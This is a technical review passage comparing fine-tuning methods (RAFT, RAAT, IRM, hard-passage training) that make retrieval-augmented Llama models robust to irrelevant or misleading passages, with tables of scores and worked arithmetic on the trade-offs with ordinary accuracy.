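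A passage can cause errors even when it doesn't contain the wrong answer. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) examined questions that Llama 2 13B answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with an irrelevant one. The wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result, but only 37% of the time when it came from a search for a different question.

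Newer models are much stronger but still make occasional mistakes on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors at random would get all four tries right about 89% of the time, so the variants probably added little difficulty. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so these results are weak evidence about how models handle misleading text.

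### Training on good and bad passages

Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on 1,000 Natural Questions examples. Each example had one passage, which was equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage from another question's search. Compared with training on top results alone, training on this mixture raised exact match from 31.4 to 33.8 when the test passages were random, close to the 34.1 of a model that trained and answered without passages. When the test passages were top results, exact match fell from 46.3 to 45.7, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. On two datasets of questions that need several steps of reasoning, the mixture improved scores with both kinds of passage.

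In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about a fixed collection of documents. Most training questions came with one right document and four distracting ones. The rest left out the right document so that the model would have to memorise the answer. The model performed best when 40% to 100% of the training questions included the right document, depending on the dataset. It also learned to quote the relevant document and write out its reasoning before answering.

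RAFT scored 35.28 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. A model trained on the same domain without documents scored 4.41 when given documents at test time and 6.38 without them. Resistance to distractors explains only part of RAFT's lead, because the other model had not been trained to read documents. Training with written reasoning also contributed, since RAFT scored 25.62 without it. The paper doesn't report a separate score for RAFT when given only the right document, so it can't show whether training on distractors lowered ordinary accuracy.

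Fang and colleagues did measure this when testing their adaptive method, RAAT. Their misleading test prompts contained a correct passage and a similar passage in which a false answer replaced the correct one. Llama 2 7B scored 73.08 F1 on these prompts after training on correct passages alone, and 86.29 after RAAT. The table compares the main experiments. The scores are exact match for Yoran and Ding, F1 for Fang, and the share of replies containing the answer for Amiraz.

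| Study | Model | Training compared | Misleading or unhelpful passages | Helpful passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoran and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | Top results alone, then an equal mixture | 31.4 → 33.8 | 46.3 → 45.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | No documents, then one right and four distracting | 4.41 → 35.28 | not reported |
| Fang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Correct passages alone, then RAAT | 73.08 → 86.29 | 80.31 → 87.15 |
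| Amiraz and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Reranked search results, then the hardest passages | 19.9 → 32.0 | 63.2 → 59.8 |
| Ding and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Top result, then RAAT | not reported | 49.15 → 44.31 |

"Helpful" means something different in each row. Only Fang and colleagues tested prompts in which every passage was correct. The top search results in Yoran's tests sometimes lack the answer. Amiraz's prompts contain the right passage among others, and Ding's contain whatever five passages the search ranked highest.

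RAAT's large gain on correct passages may come partly from training on four versions of every question. Fang's model trained with one randomly chosen passage per question is a fairer comparison. It did about as well on correct passages as the model trained on those alone, and gained 2.4 points on the prompts with a false answer. This and Yoran's result suggest that training on a moderate mixture of ordinary search results reduces a large language model's ordinary accuracy little or not at all. The clearer losses came from special penalties and deliberately difficult passages.

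### Penalties for uneven performance

RAAT includes a penalty meant to keep performance even across good and bad passages. For each question, let $L_{\max}$ be the model's loss on the version it handles worst and $L_{\min}$ its loss on the version it handles best. Apart from a term for recognising the type of passage, training minimises

$$L_{\max} + w\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})^2,$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. Fang and colleagues used 0.1.

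As written, this formula can give a model a lower total loss for doing worse on correct passages. Suppose the loss is 1.5 with a misleading passage and 0.5 with a correct one. The total is 1.5 + 0.1 × 1² = 1.6. If only the loss with the correct passage rises, to 1.0, the total falls to 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5² = 1.525. In practice, both losses depend on the same weights, so improving the worst case will often improve the best case too. In Fang's results, the penalty did no harm on correct passages, where removing it lowered F1 slightly, from 87.15 to 86.87. It helped mainly with irrelevant passages, where removing it lowered F1 from 86.80 to 83.92.

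Ding and colleagues tested RAAT on ordinary search results and found a loss with the newer of two Llama models. They also tested IRM, which penalises variation in the model's performance across different sets of passages. The scores are exact match, averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and WebQuestions, a smaller set of factual questions:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
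| None (a few examples in the prompt) | 2.21 | 34.78 |
| Correct passage, where the search found one | 39.34 | 46.01 |
| Top search result | 41.66 | 49.15 |
| Random search result | 41.07 | 48.30 |
| Irrelevant passage from another question | 39.82 | 45.87 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 |
| IRM | 46.72 | 46.86 |

With Llama 3, RAAT scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than training on the top search result across all four datasets. Ding and colleagues suggest that penalties interfere with learning from clean, relevant passages once a model is already fairly robust. The weakness of the formula above could cause this, but they didn't test the idea. They also don't report scores on deliberately misleading prompts, so how much robustness the model gained in exchange is unclear. IRM gave the best result with Llama 2 but did worse than training on random search results with Llama 3, so a penalty's benefits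 may not carry over to a model's successor.

Correcting a model's outputs can also set the balance between its performance on clean inputs and on altered ones. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) show that changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, such as typing errors and different formatting, can shift a model's internal scores in a consistent direction. The simplest version of their method adds a constant to the scores to cancel the shift.

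Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is above zero. Two clean prompts score 0.3 and −0.3, both correctly, and typing errors lower each score by 0.5. The first prompt then scores −0.2, so the model gets it wrong. Adding 0.5 to every score fixes that answer but raises the second clean prompt to 0.2, which makes its answer wrong. Adding 0.25 gives the right answer to both prompts, with and without the errors. The size of the correction works like the weight $w$, and cancelling the whole shift is not always best. But Zhou's experiments concern oversensitivity in classification, and a constant correction can't teach a model which of two passages to rely on.

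### Hard passages and ordinary accuracy

The loss that Amiraz and colleagues found after training Llama 3.1 8B on the hardest passages depended on the model and the dataset. They also trained Llama 3.2 3B, and they tested both models on three more datasets, including PopQA, another collection of factual questions. The table compares this hard training with training on reranked search results:

| Model and test | Right passage present: reranked training | Right passage present: hard training | Right passage absent: reranked training | Right passage absent: hard training |
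|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Natural Questions | 56.5 | 55.6 | 11.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 60.3 | 63.6 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 76.7 | 82.3 | 33.3 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WebQuestions | 54.1 | 58.7 | 20.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 63.2 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 75.1 | 71.2 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 87.5 | 87.0 | 58.4 | 68.9 |
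| Llama 3.1 8B, WebQuestions | 59.6 | 59.7 | 30.4 | 36.8 |

When the right passage was present, the larger model lost 3.4 and 3.9 points on two datasets and almost nothing on the other two. The smaller model lost 0.9 points on Natural Questions and gained on the rest. A shortage of parameters therefore doesn't explain the loss, because the larger model lost more overall, the reverse of the pattern in the ELECTRA comparison.

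The drop in accuracy in these tests is surprising. The prompts with the right passage also contained other passages, many chosen to distract, so a model that had become better at telling good passages from bad should have improved. Hard training seems instead to have made Llama 3.1 8B rely more on its memory and less on the passages.

One possible reason is that only half of the hard training examples contained the right passage. The overall scores imply that about 63% of the Natural Questions test prompts contained it. Those prompts came equally from ordinary search, reranked search and the hard method, so if half of the hard ones had the right passage, about 69% of the others did. If the training sets were similar, the model trained on search results saw the right passage more often, which could have taught it to rely more on passages. A fair test of difficulty would keep the share of examples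 with the right passage the same in every training set.

Whether hard training is worthwhile depends on how often the search fails. For Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, it lowered the score by 3.4 points when the right passage was present and raised it by 12.1 when the passage was absent. Hard training therefore raises the overall score if the search misses the right passage for more than 22% of questions (3.4 / (3.4 + 12.1)). On PopQA the threshold is 52%, because the gain from answering from memory was much smaller.

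### Passages that contradict memory

In one example, Yoran and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*. The model correctly answered Steve Burton without a passage, but got the answer wrong when given one about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a character called Cooper. Fine-tuning on such examples rewards the model for keeping the answer it gives without a passage.

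Suppose the producers recast the role after the model's pretraining, and the search finds a correct article naming the new actor. This name also differs from the one the model learned. If the training that corrected the first error taught the model that such passages are usually wrong, it will incorrectly answer Steve Burton.

A simple calculation shows when this habit pays. Let $m$ be the probability that the model's memory is right and $r$ the probability that the passage is right. Assume that the two are independent and that nothing in the text reveals whether the passage is reliable. The passage alone is right with probability $r(1 - m)$, and memory alone is right with probability $m(1 - r)$. Following the passage is better when

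$$r(1 - m) > m(1 - r), \quad \text{that is, when } r > m.$$

Suppose a model's memory is right for 60% of the training questions and the retrieved passage is right for 50%. The model then does best in training by always following its memory. If later passages are right 90% of the time, that rule still gives 60% accuracy, while following the passages would give 90%. A real model can often detect that a passage is off topic, so it wouldn't need to apply one rule to every passage. False passages that look just like true ones, such as Fang's passages with a swapped answer, are harder to handle.

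The choice of training questions can strengthen the habit. For Natural Questions, Yoran and colleagues kept only questions that a version of GPT-3 could answer without a passage. They wanted to avoid teaching the model to invent answers, but the filter also removed many questions on which a passage would have corrected a language model's memory. Llama 2 13B could answer fewer questions from memory than GPT-3, so passages could still correct it on some of the remaining questions.

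Yoran and colleagues also tested a filter instead of training, and measured how much accuracy the system lost when it rejected too many passages. A second model checked whether the passage supported the answer. If it found no support, the system used the answer that Llama 2 gave without a passage. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, the filter raised F1 from 27.0 to 32.0 with random passages but lowered it from 56.0 to 39.9 with top search results. The researchers inspected cases in which the passage had helped but the filter had found little support for the answer. In about half of them, the passage did support it.

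Fine-tuning was far less damaging, since Yoran's mixture caused no loss on the same dataset. In Ding's experiments, Llama 3 8B scored 45.87 after training only on irrelevant passages, just 3.3 points below its score after training on top search results. It would probably have lost much more if it had learned to ignore passages altogether.

Amiraz's results for Llama 3.1 8B offer some evidence of a smaller effect. After hard training, the model's scores without the right passage were lowest on PopQA and Natural Questions, which suggests that its memory was least reliable there. Those are also the two datasets on which it lost accuracy with the right passage present. This pattern would be expected if the model had come to rely too much on its memory, but the smaller Llama model doesn't show it.

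Even without such training, a model's performance can drop significantly when a passage contradicts the answer it would give from memory, according to a 2024 study by Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty that Amiraz and colleagues cite. The main results of the training experiments don't report questions with such conflicts separately. Researchers could isolate them by first asking each model every question without a passage, then giving it the correct passage for the questions it got wrong. If training on bad passages makes models rely more on memory, the model fine-tuned on them should correct fewer of these answers than a model trained on the same questions with good passages.
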